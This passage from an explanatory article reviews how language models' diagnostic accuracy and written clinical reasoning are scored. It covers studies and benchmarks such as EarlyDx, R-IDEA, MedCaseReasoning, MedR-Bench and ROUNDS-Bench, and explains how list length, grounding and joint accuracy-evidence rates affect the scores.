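| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 had an acceptable list for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the physicians. By admission, it had an acceptable list for only two more patients than the better physician. The admission notes included the treating doctors' assessment and plan, so some of the later success may have come from reading a diagnosis those doctors had already made.

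Brodeur and colleagues also scored written reasoning on 20 four-stage teaching cases. They marked each response out of ten on the R-IDEA scale, which covers the summary of the case, the differential, the explanation of the leading diagnosis and the justification of the alternatives. The o1-preview model got full marks on 78 of 80 responses. In an earlier study of the same cases, GPT-4 got full marks on 47 of 80, attending physicians on 28 of 80 and doctors in training on 16 of 72.

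R-IDEA measures how well someone documents their reasoning, so a physician who thinks of a good reason but doesn't write it down loses points. Better documentation also didn't clearly come with safer differentials. For 18 of the cases, the researchers measured the share of dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses that appeared in the differential at triage. The median for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly higher than for GPT-4 or either group of physicians.

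Two further experiments compared total scores on detailed marking schemes. On five cases about managing a patient's care, o1-preview's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources and 41% for physicians using GPT-4. On six diagnostic cases that had never been public, it scored 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using conventional resources. With so few cases, the difference in diagnostic scores was not quite statistically significant.

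### Long lists and earlier physicians

allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the text of an online letter to *Science*, objects that these scores favour long answers. The instructions for the published cases set no limit on the length of the differential, and a wrong entry cost nothing. On 101 of those cases, o1-preview's top-1 accuracy was 66.3% and its top-10 accuracy was 81.2%. The letter attributes the 15-point difference to listing more diagnoses rather than to diagnostic precision.

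But physicians' scores also rise when graders read further down their lists. In McDuff and colleagues' study, unassisted clinicians went from 15.9% for their first diagnosis to 33.6% for their whole list, a slightly larger gain. On the 101 cases, o1-preview also beat physicians on the first diagnosis alone, so long lists can't explain its whole lead. Nor can they explain the emergency results, because everyone was limited to five diagnoses. (The letter describes the 67.1% at triage as correct diagnoses at the top of the list, but it counts a match or near match in any of the five places.)

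The objection is stronger for the management cases. One question about investigating weight loss offered 19 points across 22 possible items, with no penalty for any item, so ordering every test would have been a good strategy. The scoring of test plans for the published cases had a similar problem. For a patient with Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the plan still earned one point out of two.

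Graders can rate a differential as a whole to discourage systems from padding it. In *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, an evaluation of the company Babylon's diagnostic system, doctors could mark a differential down for including diseases unrelated to the patient's symptoms.

The letter also points out that five of the six experiments took their physician results from earlier publications. The model answered the same cases as those physicians, but its answers were graded later by different people, who may have been more generous. GPT-4's 42% on the management cases also came from the earlier study. The rise from 42% to 89% could reflect better judgement, longer answers or easier marking, and the published scores can't separate the three. The emergency experiment avoids this problem because the same graders scored all the lists.

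The emergency experiment has a different weakness. The emergency physician Kristen Panthagani notes in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things) that both physicians specialised in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. She adds that emergency doctors deliberately fill a short list with conditions that could kill the patient, even unlikely ones. For chest pain, they might list a heart attack and leave out heartburn. If the patient has heartburn, the list scores badly even though the doctor did the job well.

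Adam Rodman, a senior author of the study, discussed it with Narang in June 2026 in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* He said the study's basic claim is that the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data, but that this doesn't mean using them would improve patient care. He didn't address the scoring of long lists there. The *Science* paper acknowledges that o1-preview showed no robust improvement over earlier models on the cannot-miss diagnoses or the six unpublished cases.

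### Could anyone have known yet?

Brodeur and colleagues set each emergency patient's reference diagnosis by reading the entire medical record, including follow-up visits. This makes the reference more reliable, but some diagnoses may have been impossible to reach at triage. The comparison between o1 and the physicians is fair because they all had the same information. The 67.1% is harder to interpret by itself, since nobody knows how high a perfect reasoner could have scored.

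Li and colleagues built EarlyDx to deal with this problem. It contains 154,834 emergency visits that ended in admission to hospital, and the systems see only information dated no later than the admission. A language model compared each of the 242,729 diagnoses recorded for these visits with that information and sorted them into three groups:

- **Supported (32.7%):** a specific finding, such as a scan report or a laboratory result, directly backs the diagnosis.
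- **Partially supported (37.0%):** the evidence is indirect, such as a medicine the patient takes at home or a suggestive sign that doesn't confirm the disease.
- **Unsupported (30.4%):** the diagnosis depends on something missing from the record, such as a bacterial culture that came back later or a scan from another hospital.

The main score uses only the supported diagnoses, which avoids the penalty an ordinary test would give a system for failing to guess an unsupported one. When four clinicians rechecked 1,000 visits, at least three of them agreed with the model's sorting 76% of the time.

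EarlyDx dates a test by when it took place, not by when doctors could read the result. A scan from just before admission counts even if the radiologist finished the report afterwards, so some "supported" diagnoses may rest on results that the doctors didn't have yet. When the researchers dated tests by when the results became available instead, they removed 19.3% of the radiology reports and 2.7% of the laboratory results.

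This approach also changes which patients count towards the main score. If the woman with the hip replacement had her scan after admission, her swollen calf and recent operation would probably make "pulmonary embolism" only partially supported, so her case would be excluded. If she had the scan before admission, the diagnosis would be fully supported, but the radiology report would probably name the clot. A system could then copy the answer, and the score would be a poor measure of its ability to recognise an embolism from her symptoms.

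EarlyDx also penalises extra diagnoses. Recall is the share of reference diagnoses that a system finds, and precision is the share of its own diagnoses that match one. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude Opus 4.8 found a larger share of the diagnoses than a small Qwen model that the researchers had trained on EarlyDx cases, with a recall of 0.83 compared with 0.54. But Claude's precision was only 0.17, compared with 0.48 for the Qwen model, which left it with a lower F1 (0.28 compared with 0.51).

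Claude gave an average of 5.78 diagnoses per visit and the reference had about 1.43, so Claude's precision would have been only about 0.25 even if it had matched every reference diagnosis. A clinician working from the same records also listed more diagnoses than the reference and had an F1 of 0.31. The reference consists of the diagnoses recorded for billing, so F1 can penalise good practice, because a disease that a doctor sensibly considered and then ruled out counts as an error. Top-10 accuracy can reward padding the list with extra diagnoses.

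### What a perfect accuracy score leaves out

Suppose every reference diagnosis is certain and reachable, and everyone accepts the matching rule. Two systems that each diagnose 90 of 100 patients correctly then have the same accuracy, even if one misses ten pulmonary embolisms and the other misses ten colds.

Li and colleagues examined six conditions that need urgent treatment, including pulmonary embolism, sepsis and stroke. Their Qwen model had the best overall F1 but found only 54% of these cases, compared with 78% for the clinician. Claude found 85%, but it flagged 46 of 200 visits, although only 14 patients had one of the conditions. A hospital choosing between these systems would need to know how much harm a missed case does and how many false alarms its staff can handle.

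An average score can also hide poor performance for some patients. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, points out that the *Science* paper doesn't analyse where o1 fails, so o1's errors could be concentrated among older patients or those with unusual symptoms. In EarlyDx, the Qwen model's F1 was 0.80 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.72 for those over 75. Older patients tend to have more diagnoses, which may explain part of the difference.

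Accuracy doesn't show whether a system's confidence is appropriate, either. Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview to estimate the probability that a patient had pneumonia before any test. An expert panel had put it at 25–42%, but the model's median estimate was 70%, and the median among 553 clinicians was 80%. If the patient did have pneumonia, a grader who checked only the diagnosis would mark both the model and the clinicians correct.

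Finally, a correct diagnosis may involve no diagnostic reasoning. Li and colleagues found that 43% of the supported diagnoses already appeared by name in the record. Models without special training found 37–65% of these but only 3–31% of the diagnoses they had to infer, while the clinician did about equally well on both. The exact figures are doubtful, because the same study gives Claude an overall recall of 0.83, which is higher than either range allows. But it is plausible that models do better on named diagnoses, since copying a diagnosis is easier than working it out.

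As Hirosawa and colleagues note, a diagnosis can also appear in a top-*k* list when the case gives it only weak support.

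## Scoring the evidence

Before graders can score the reasons in an answer, they have to decide what good reasons look like. Medical teachers had to do this long before language models existed, because they need to know how a trainee argues as well as whether the trainee is right. The R-IDEA scale, on which o1-preview did well, comes from their work.

### A scale built for doctors

Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA) divides ten points among four domains, from the case summary to the explanation of alternative diagnoses. Teachers use it to score real hospital notes. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, clinicians rated the differential diagnosis and the explanation on three levels each in admission notes written by residents (doctors in specialist training).

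Stephanie Cabral and colleagues applied the scale to GPT-4 in *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024). Their hospital described the design in *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (Mitchell, 2024). Twenty-one attending physicians and 18 residents each worked through one of 20 cases in four stages: the complaint and vital signs, further questions, the physical examination, and test results. At every stage they wrote a differential diagnosis and justified it. GPT-4 did all 20 cases with the same instructions. The scores below come from MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test*.

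| | GPT-4 | Attending physicians | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median R-IDEA score | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Estimated probability of scoring 8 or more | 99% | 76% | 56% |
| Responses with incorrect reasoning | 13.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% |

GPT-4 and the physicians had similar diagnostic accuracy. The residents scored lowest for reasoning but made the fewest reasoning errors. If about 99% of GPT-4's responses scored 8 or more, nearly all of the 13.8% that contained faulty reasoning must have done so too. A response can evidently score highly for including every part of an argument, even when one part is wrong.

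The residents may have made fewer mistakes partly because they wrote less and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

GPT-4's lead also depends on the cases. *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models* used the same scale for ten rheumatology cases, on which ten residents had a median score of 7.0. A GPT-4 model with extra training scored 8.5, but ordinary GPT-4 scored 7.5, not significantly higher than the residents.

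A total out of ten hides which part of the argument failed, so many newer scoring methods mark the parts separately.

### Is the finding in the record?

To score grounding, a grader splits an answer into single claims about the patient and looks for each one in the information the system had. For example, "Her swollen calf and raised D-dimer suggest a clot" contains two findings and an inference. If the chart records the swollen calf but not the raised D-dimer, one of the two findings is grounded.

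Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, ask graders to separate documented findings, inferences and general medical knowledge. Unlike a documented finding, an inference may go beyond the record if it is clinically defensible and suitably hedged. For the woman with the hip replacement, "She may have a clot in her leg" is acceptable, but "an ultrasound shows a clot in her leg" is not, because her record contains no ultrasound. Nobody has yet measured how consistently graders apply this rubric.

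Graders also have to decide how to score a claim that the record neither confirms nor contradicts. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, had a language model compare each claim with a patient's discharge notes and label it supported, contradicted or not in context. They counted only contradictions in their published error rate. By that rule, citing a shadow on the woman's clear radiograph is an error, but citing a raised D-dimer is not, because her chart has no D-dimer result to contradict.

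A good justification often includes general medical knowledge that a patient's notes won't mention, such as the fact that surgery raises the risk of clots. A grader who counted every claim missing from the notes as an error would mark that justification down. Graders can avoid this by first separating claims about the patient from claims about medicine. They then treat a missing claim as invented only if it is about the patient, and check missing medical claims against other sources.

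### Does the finding favour this disease?

A grounded finding can still be useless. To score support, a grader compares how often the finding occurs in patients with the stated disease and in patients with a rival disease. For embolism and pneumonia,

odds of embolism over pneumonia after the finding = odds before × (share of embolism patients with the finding ÷ share of pneumonia patients with it)

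Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of patients with an embolism have a swollen calf and only 3% of patients with pneumonia do. A swollen calf then multiplies the odds of embolism relative to pneumonia by ten. If 80% of both groups are breathless, breathlessness multiplies the odds by one, leaving them unchanged.

Graders rarely have such figures for every finding and every pair of diseases, so they mostly rely on judgement. Jiang and colleagues accept that few clinical inferences are conclusive, and ask whether each one is defensible given the evidence available at that point. They reserve the top mark for answers that explain why the evidence favours one interpretation without overstating the case for it.

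Related findings are easy to count twice. The swelling and tenderness in the woman's calf would probably come from the same clot, so an answer overstates the evidence if it multiplies the odds separately for each. A swollen calf favours embolism over pneumonia, but it doesn't help distinguish an embolism from a clot that is still in the leg.

### Comparing the answer with a clinician's reasons

Scoring completeness requires a list of what the answer should have contained, usually drawn from a doctor's written reasoning about the same case.

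Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, built 14,489 cases from published case reports and kept 897 for testing. They had OpenAI's o4-mini extract the reasons that the report's authors gave for their diagnosis, and then had the same model look for each reason in the tested model's reasoning. The score for a case is

recall = reasons from the report that the model also gives ÷ all reasons from the report

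and the final figure is the average over all cases.

In one case, a patient with Wilson disease, which makes copper build up in the body, had received a liver transplant and later became psychotic. The case report gave a diagnosis of schizophrenia after excluding three explanations: a return of the Wilson disease, a side effect of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and drug use or another medical condition. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned only the first, diagnosed a psychosis caused by the transplant, and scored one out of three. After the researchers retrained it on clinicians' reasons, it covered all three and gave the right diagnosis.

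The retrained model's reasoning also contains a mistake. It uses the patient's low tacrolimus level to dismiss the possibility that the patient had stopped taking the anti-rejection drugs and was rejecting the liver, but a low level is what a doctor would expect in someone who had stopped taking the drug. The mistake did not lower the model's recall score, because recall measures only whether the reference reasons are present.

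DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recall, at 64.2%. It diagnosed 32.0% of the cases correctly on a single attempt and 48.0% when the researchers gave it ten attempts and counted a case as correct if any attempt succeeded. They measured recall on a successful attempt whenever there was one, so 64.2% probably overstates the recall of its typical answer. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate model, at 64.5% over ten attempts, but it has no recall score because OpenAI doesn't release its full reasoning.

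Models often left out a rival diagnosis or the finding that excluded it. One patient had adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory illness that can resemble Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection. The case report ruled out the infection because the rash was salmon-coloured and worsened when the fever rose. A small model called m1-7b-23k diagnosed the infection without accounting for these features of the rash.

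Recall and accuracy tended to rise together across models, but retraining could change one without much effect on the other. It raised the ten-attempt accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by about 15 percentage points but its recall by only 3. Qwen-2.5-7B gained 14 points in accuracy and 16 in recall.

### Efficiency, factuality and completeness

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also drew on case reports in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, but they measured more than recall. Their test set, MedR-Bench, has 957 diagnostic cases. A grading program built on GPT-4o splits a model's reasoning into steps and checks whether each one adds something towards the answer. It labels steps ineffective if they only restate the case, repeat an earlier conclusion or are irrelevant. For each effective step, the program searches the web, summarises the top three pages and checks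 whether the step agrees with them. Finally, it checks whether each step of the published reasoning appears in the model's answer.

Efficiency = effective steps ÷ all steps

Factuality = factually correct effective steps ÷ effective steps

Completeness = reference steps that appear in the answer ÷ all reference steps

The table gives the results when the models received every test result in the report.

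| Model (release) | Diagnostic accuracy | Efficiency | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 89.8% | 97.2% | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 86.8% | 95.9% | 98.2% | 83.3% |
| Qwen-QwQ (November 2024) | 85.1% | 71.2% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Baichuan-M1 (January 2025) | 84.4% | 92.8% | 96.8% | 75.1% |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 83.9% | 94.3% | 94.9% | 75.4% |

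Four of the five models scored above 90% for factuality, but all five left out between a sixth and a quarter of the reference steps, so a doctor reading their output would have missed part of the argument. DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate model but ranked third for completeness.

The factuality figures apply to single steps, so the error rate for whole justifications can be much higher. If a justification has ten effective steps and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of such justifications are free of errors.

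MedR-Bench's factuality score also differs from grounding. The program compares each step with medical web pages, and its published description doesn't mention a check against the patient's own record. The step "Her raised D-dimer suggests a clot" might therefore pass even if her record shows no raised D-dimer, since many web pages confirm that a raised D-dimer can mean a clot.

### Steps written by experts

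For MedThink-Bench, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had medical experts write the reference reasoning themselves. They collected 500 difficult questions on diagnosis, treatment and eight other areas. Two physicians annotated each question, and a third settled disagreements. A judge model then took the experts' steps one at a time and decided whether the tested model's explanation supported each of them:

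step score = expert steps that the explanation supports ÷ all expert steps

Zhou and colleagues criticise MedCaseReasoning for treating reasoning generated by a language model as the truth. This criticism seems too harsh, since the model extracted reasons that clinicians had published, and physicians who reviewed 100 cases judged 93% of the reasoning faithful to the report and clinically relevant. But extraction can still introduce errors, a risk that MedThink-Bench avoids.

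Of the twelve models Zhou and colleagues tested, o3 answered the most questions correctly (69.2%). Google's MedGemma-27B had the highest step score (76.9%) but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. The researchers suggest that models often reach a wrong answer through partly sound reasoning, and sometimes reach a right one through flawed reasoning.

The gap has other possible explanations too. The researchers extracted the final answers with fixed text patterns, which could have missed some of MedGemma's correct answers if their format was unusual. o3 may also have used steps that it didn't write down. A gap this wide probably reflects some real difference between answering and explaining, but the measured size is hard to trust.

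Giving the judge model the experts' list of steps made a large difference to its scores. When it had to determine the required steps itself, it gave every model between 82% and 91%, whereas human experts gave the same models between 45% and 76%. Without the list, it apparently rated most explanations as complete if they were fluent.

### A good argument that the reference doesn't contain

Recall and step scores compare an answer with one reference argument, as if that argument listed everything that matters. Suppose the reference for the woman with the hip replacement gives four reasons: her operation, her sudden breathlessness, her swollen calf, and the clear radiograph that counts against pneumonia. Another doctor orders the scan because the woman's Wells score is high, at 7.5. The Wells score covers two of those reasons, the operation and the calf, so this doctor scores 50% despite following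 Creager's guideline.

Extra valid reasons don't lower an answer's recall. Wu and colleagues chose recall partly because case reports don't list every valid reason, and precision would have counted the unlisted ones as errors. But recall falls when an answer gives an unlisted valid reason in place of a listed one.

Case reports make this worse because their authors already know the diagnosis and write partly to teach. One report in MedCaseReasoning describes a woman with abscesses in both Bartholin's glands, which lie beside the opening of the vagina. The report rejects benign tumours, rejects a rare kind of cyst, and notes that the scan shows fluid collections exactly where the glands are. A doctor who argued only from the scan would score one out of three, although the scan is the strongest of these reasons.

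Wu and colleagues accept that recall measures agreement with clinicians' reasoning and is not a single gold standard. A low score is therefore a reason to read the answer before judging it poor.

Jiang and colleagues propose giving credit for any defensible equivalent of a required step. Graders would have a list of the critical components for each case, and an answer missing any of them could score at most 2 out of 5 for completeness. This is fairer to unusual arguments, but graders must decide what counts as equivalent. Researchers could also collect reasoning from several doctors and score each answer against the closest match, but this would cost more per case.

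### What else could it be?

A justification should also explain why the diagnosis is more likely than the alternatives. The grader compares the alternatives in the answer with those a careful doctor would have considered at the time, and checks that the answer gives a reason for ranking each one lower. Jiang and colleagues want the scoring key to list the acceptable alternatives and the dangerous diseases that look similar, so that graders don't penalise a sensible list for omitting a diagnosis that only later tests could reveal.

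A model's marks for considering alternative diagnoses can differ considerably from its accuracy. Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, had two physicians mark five models on 180 short cases. Their 18-point scale has separate marks for using the case findings (5), medical knowledge (3), alternative diagnoses (1), logical structure (4), expression (2) and the final diagnosis (3). In English, DeepSeek-R1 got full marks for the final diagnosis in 78.1% of the assessments and for alternative diagnoses in 64.7%. Llama-3.1-405B got full marks less often for the final diagnosis (68.1%) but more often for alternative diagnoses (81.7%).

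The language of the prompt also affected the two marks differently. When the researchers switched from English to French, GPT-4-Turbo's share of full marks for alternatives fell from 78.1% to 65.0%. Its marks for the final diagnosis also fell, but that drop could easily be due to chance. A hospital in France that looked only at the diagnoses might have missed the drop in marks for alternatives.

These figures are rough because the two physicians agreed only slightly on this criterion. A mechanical comparison can also earn the same single point as a thoughtful one. Some models ruled out diseases by listing absent symptoms, for example dismissing meningitis because the patient had no fever, but didn't identify which of the remaining diseases mattered most.

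### Is the medicine right?

General statements need to be checked against textbooks, guidelines or research. Jang and colleagues split each explanation into single claims and compared these with an expert's written explanation of the answer. If that didn't settle a claim, they searched a collection of 346,691 passages from medical textbooks and reference articles. They then separated false claims, which a reference refuted, from claims that no reference could confirm or refute. An invented statistic, such as a symptom "seen in roughly 12%" of patients, often ends up in the second group.

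On 200 medical exam questions, GPT-5.4-mini had a false-claim rate of 4.2% and an uncheckable-claim rate of 11.0%. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash answered more questions correctly, but its rates were higher, at 5.6% and 14.7%. When three copies of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash played specialists and a fourth combined their views, the false-claim rate fell to 4.9% but the uncheckable-claim rate rose to 17.4%. A grader who counted only false claims would have recorded an improvement and missed the rise in uncheckable ones.

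A claim that can't be checked may be true but missing from the collection, so this method can penalise a model for stating an obscure fact. MedR-Bench's web search covers more sources, but the first three pages it finds may be unreliable. Neither method measures whether a true statement matters for the patient.

### Checking a citation

When an answer cites published research, a grader has to check whether the source exists, whether it contains the claim, whether it applies to this patient, and how strong the research is.

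Suppose a system tells the woman's doctor to order a D-dimer test before any scan, citing Creager's guideline, which recommends this for patients with a low or intermediate probability of embolism. Her Wells score puts her in the high-probability group, so the recommendation doesn't apply to her. A grader who checked only that the guideline exists and recommends the test would pass this citation, even though following the advice could delay her scan.

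Each check has its own difficulties. A dead link may mean that the model invented the page or that the publisher moved it. A source may support half of a sentence without addressing the rest. Whether the source applies to the patient depends on details such as age, pregnancy or a recent operation, so the grader has to read the chart as well as the paper. A report on a single patient can be genuine, accurately quoted and relevant but still be weak evidence for a diagnosis.

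Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues automated the first two checks in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025). Their program, SourceCheckup, splits an answer into statements and compares each one with the sources cited for it. They ran it on seven models' answers to 800 common medical questions, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

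Those two figures for GPT-4o imply that its unsupported statements were concentrated in some of its answers. More than half of the answers were fully supported. If every statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 49% of answers with two statements would be fully supported, and only 17% of answers with five. A doctor who checks one citation may therefore get some idea of how far to trust the rest of that answer.

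SourceCheckup doesn't measure whether a source applies to the patient or how strong the study is. An answer could pass it completely while relying on good research about a different kind of patient.

### Three answers, part by part

The three systems that advised on the woman before her scan show how the parts differ. The completeness row uses the four reference reasons listed earlier.

| | First system: embolism | Second system: embolism | Third system: pneumonia |
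|---|---|---|---|
| **Findings cited** | Operation, sudden breathlessness, swollen calf, clear radiograph | Raised D-dimer | Shadow on the radiograph |
| **Grounding** | 4 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| **Support, if the findings were true** | Strong | Weak, because surgery also raises D-dimer | Strong |
| **Completeness** | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| **Alternatives** | Gives a reason against pneumonia | None | None |
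| **Medical knowledge** | Correct | Correct | Correct |

All three systems get full marks for medical knowledge, since clots do raise D-dimer and pneumonia does cause shadows. The third system's evidence would also strongly support its diagnosis if the radiograph showed what the system reports. Two of the answers rest on invented findings, and only the grounding row shows this.

Suppose the second system writes a longer answer that keeps the invented D-dimer and adds the four real findings. Its completeness rises from 0% to 100%, and its grounding rises from 0% to 80% because four of its five findings are now real. If it also mentions five true but irrelevant details, such as the patient's age and normal temperature, nine of its ten findings are real and its grounding reaches 90%. The answer still contains the false test result, and the doctor has more text to read before finding it. A grader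 can stop extra details from raising the grounding score by counting invented findings instead of taking a percentage.

Longer reasoning also earned marks in the published tests. Across the models in MedCaseReasoning, reasoning length correlated with recall at 0.79. That alone doesn't show that length earns marks, because better models may also write more. MedR-Bench offers a closer comparison, since DeepSeek-R1 produces long thinking before a shorter formal answer. When Qiu and colleagues scored the thinking instead of the answer, completeness rose from 78.3% to 90.8% and efficiency fell from 97.2% to 89.7%. Some of the steps missing from the answer were in the thinking, but a doctor who reads only the answer wouldn't see them.

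Short answers can also earn undeserved points. Bazoge and colleagues gave all 3 points for medical knowledge to any answer that used none from outside the case, and the point for alternatives whenever the case didn't call for any. A correct diagnosis in one clear sentence could therefore earn 9 of the 18 points before graders checked it for findings: 3 for the diagnosis, 3 for knowledge, 2 for expression and 1 for alternatives. The researchers acknowledge that these defaults may have inflated the scores of models that wrote very little.

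Penalising length directly would cause other problems. Jiang and colleagues warn graders not to confuse efficiency with brevity, because an explanation of what is uncertain may be worth the space. If the first system added that nobody had measured the woman's D-dimer, the sentence would match none of the four reference reasons, and MedR-Bench's program might discount it as a restatement of the case. Her doctor would still learn from it that the second system's main finding was false.

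## Combining the two scores

Researchers usually average the graders' marks for diagnoses and for justifications separately, then report the two averages side by side. These averages can't show whether the good evidence was given for the correct diagnoses or the wrong ones.

### The ROUNDS-Bench scales

Zhan and colleagues turned their 468 simulated patients into a benchmark, ROUNDS-Bench, which gives each answer two scores, each from 0 to 2. A diagnosis gets 2 if it means the same as the reference diagnosis and has the right subtype, so "heart attack" matches "myocardial infarction". It gets 1 if it belongs to the right family but has the wrong subtype or is too vague, such as "meningitis" for viral meningitis. It gets 0 if it is wrong or only names a symptom.

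The model must also list three pieces of evidence. When it had to question the simulated patient, a grounding check compares each item with what the patient revealed and counts any item that doesn't appear there as hallucinated. The evidence scores 2 if all three items are real and clearly support the diagnosis. It scores 1 if only one or two are valid or the link to the diagnosis is weak, and 0 if the items are all invented, contradict the record or are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

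If a model diagnosed embolism in the woman with the hip replacement and cited her operation, her swollen calf and her clear radiograph, its evidence would score 2. If it cited a raised D-dimer instead of the radiograph, its evidence would score 1. But the scale puts little weight on completeness, so a model can cite three findings that favour its diagnosis, leave out one that counts against it, and still get full marks.

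Zhan and colleagues calculate three rates from these marks:

Exact Diagnostic Accuracy (ExactAcc) = cases with 2 for the diagnosis ÷ all cases

Strict Evidence Quality (StrictEQ) = cases with 2 for the evidence ÷ all cases

Fully Supported Accuracy (FSA) = cases with 2 for both ÷ all cases

FSA is the share of diagnoses that are both correct and supported by the evidence, with a strict standard for each. To calculate it, researchers must look at each patient's two scores together.

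### Two systems with the same averages

Suppose two systems advise on the same 100 patients, and graders sort the answers into the four possible outcomes.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported correct | 55 | 35 |
| Unsupported correct | 15 | 35 |
| Supported wrong | 5 | 25 |
| Unsupported wrong | 25 | 5 |
| **Accuracy** | **70%** | **70%** |
| **Answers with good evidence** | **60%** | **60%** |

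A doctor would have very different experiences with these systems, but a report that gave only the two averages would make them look identical. System A's diagnosis is right in 55 of 60 cases (92%) when its evidence is good, but in only 15 of 40 (38%) when its evidence is poor. The doctor can therefore use the quality of the evidence to decide which diagnoses to trust.

The same habit would mislead her with System B. Its diagnosis is right in 58% of the cases with good evidence and 88% of the cases with poor evidence. A system might behave like this if it recognised many cases from its training data and gave careless reasons for them, but argued carefully about unfamiliar patients and often got their diagnoses wrong.

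### What two averages can establish

The averages do set limits on the number of unsupported correct diagnoses. Let *a* be the share of correct diagnoses, *e* the share of answers with good evidence, and *j* the share with both. Since every answer in *j* is correct and has good evidence, *j* can't be larger than *a* or *e*. It also can't be too small. Only 1 − *e* of the answers have poor evidence, so if *a* is larger than that, the remaining correct diagnoses must have good evidence. Therefore

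max(0, *a* + *e* − 1) ≤ *j* ≤ min(*a*, *e*)

The share of unsupported correct diagnoses is *a* − *j*. Subtracting each limit from *a* gives

max(0, *a* − *e*) ≤ unsupported correct ≤ min(*a*, 1 − *e*)

For systems A and B, this range runs from 10% to 40%. Their actual shares, 15% and 35%, lie near opposite ends of it.

When Gemini-2.5-Pro had to gather its own evidence in ROUNDS-Bench, its ExactAcc was 49.4% and its StrictEQ was 42.5%. Zhan and colleagues subtract one from the other and infer that about 7% of its answers were correct diagnoses without adequate evidence. But 6.9% is the minimum, and it holds only if every answer with full marks for evidence also had the right diagnosis. The 57.5% of answers that fell short on evidence could include all the correct ones. From these two scores alone, the share of unsupported correct diagnoses could therefore be anywhere from 6.9% (about 32 patients)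 to 49.4% (all 231 patients whom the model diagnosed correctly).

If evidence and correctness were unrelated, the figure would be 49.4% × 57.5%, or about 28%. It is probably lower, because a model that finds the right evidence should be more likely to name the right disease, though System B shows this isn't guaranteed.

Other models in the same test show why subtraction fails. Baichuan-M1-14B scored 44.9% on both measures, so subtracting would suggest that it had no unsupported correct diagnoses, although all of its correct diagnoses could have been unsupported. For DeepSeek-v3, with an ExactAcc of 46.2% and a StrictEQ of 50.2%, the answer would be −4%. (The paper's text gives DeepSeek-v3 a StrictEQ of 54.3%, which would make it −8%.)

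FSA would settle the matter, but Zhan and colleagues show it only in a bar chart without the values. Even an exact figure would need careful interpretation, because they describe correct diagnoses without sufficient evidence as "hallucinated reasoning", yet an answer with two sound findings and one weak one also falls short of the top evidence score. Some of the model's correct diagnoses that count as unsupported may therefore contain nothing invented.

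The limits are much tighter when both rates are high. If 95% of answers are correct and 90% have good evidence, then between 5% and 10% of answers must be correct but lack good evidence.

Publishing the joint rate removes the uncertainty. *MamaReason* (2026) does this for a test with 217 pairs of cases, each an original case and an altered version. One model diagnosed 82.9% of the originals and 73.3% of the altered cases correctly. From those rates alone, it could have diagnosed both cases correctly in anywhere from 56.2% to 73.3% of the pairs. The published joint rate is 63.6%, so a reader can work out that the model got both diagnoses right in 138 pairs, only the original in 42, only the altered case in 21, and neither in 16. Both scores here are for diagnosis, but the arithmetic is the same for a diagnosis and its evidence.

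### Whose diagnosis should the evidence support?

The four-way table also depends on whether graders judge how well the evidence supports the system's own diagnosis or the reference diagnosis. Researchers don't always state which one they used. The choice makes no difference when the system is correct, since the two diagnoses are the same, but it largely determines the evidence score when the system is wrong.

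The patient in the earlier example had a swollen calf and a recent operation, but her scan showed no clot. Suppose her breathlessness came from asthma. A system diagnosed embolism and cited her real findings. If the grader asks whether those findings support embolism, the evidence passes and the answer is a supported wrong diagnosis. If the grader asks whether they support asthma, the evidence fails, because neither an operation nor a swollen calf points to asthma. The system then loses marks for its reasoning because of a scan result it didn't have.

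Judging evidence against the reference diagnosis therefore leaves almost no cases in the "supported wrong" cell. If that cell were empty, System A's rate of good evidence would drop from 60% to 55%, and System B's from 60% to 35%. The evidence score would then partly repeat the accuracy score, and a reader could no longer tell that System B often gives good evidence for a wrong diagnosis.

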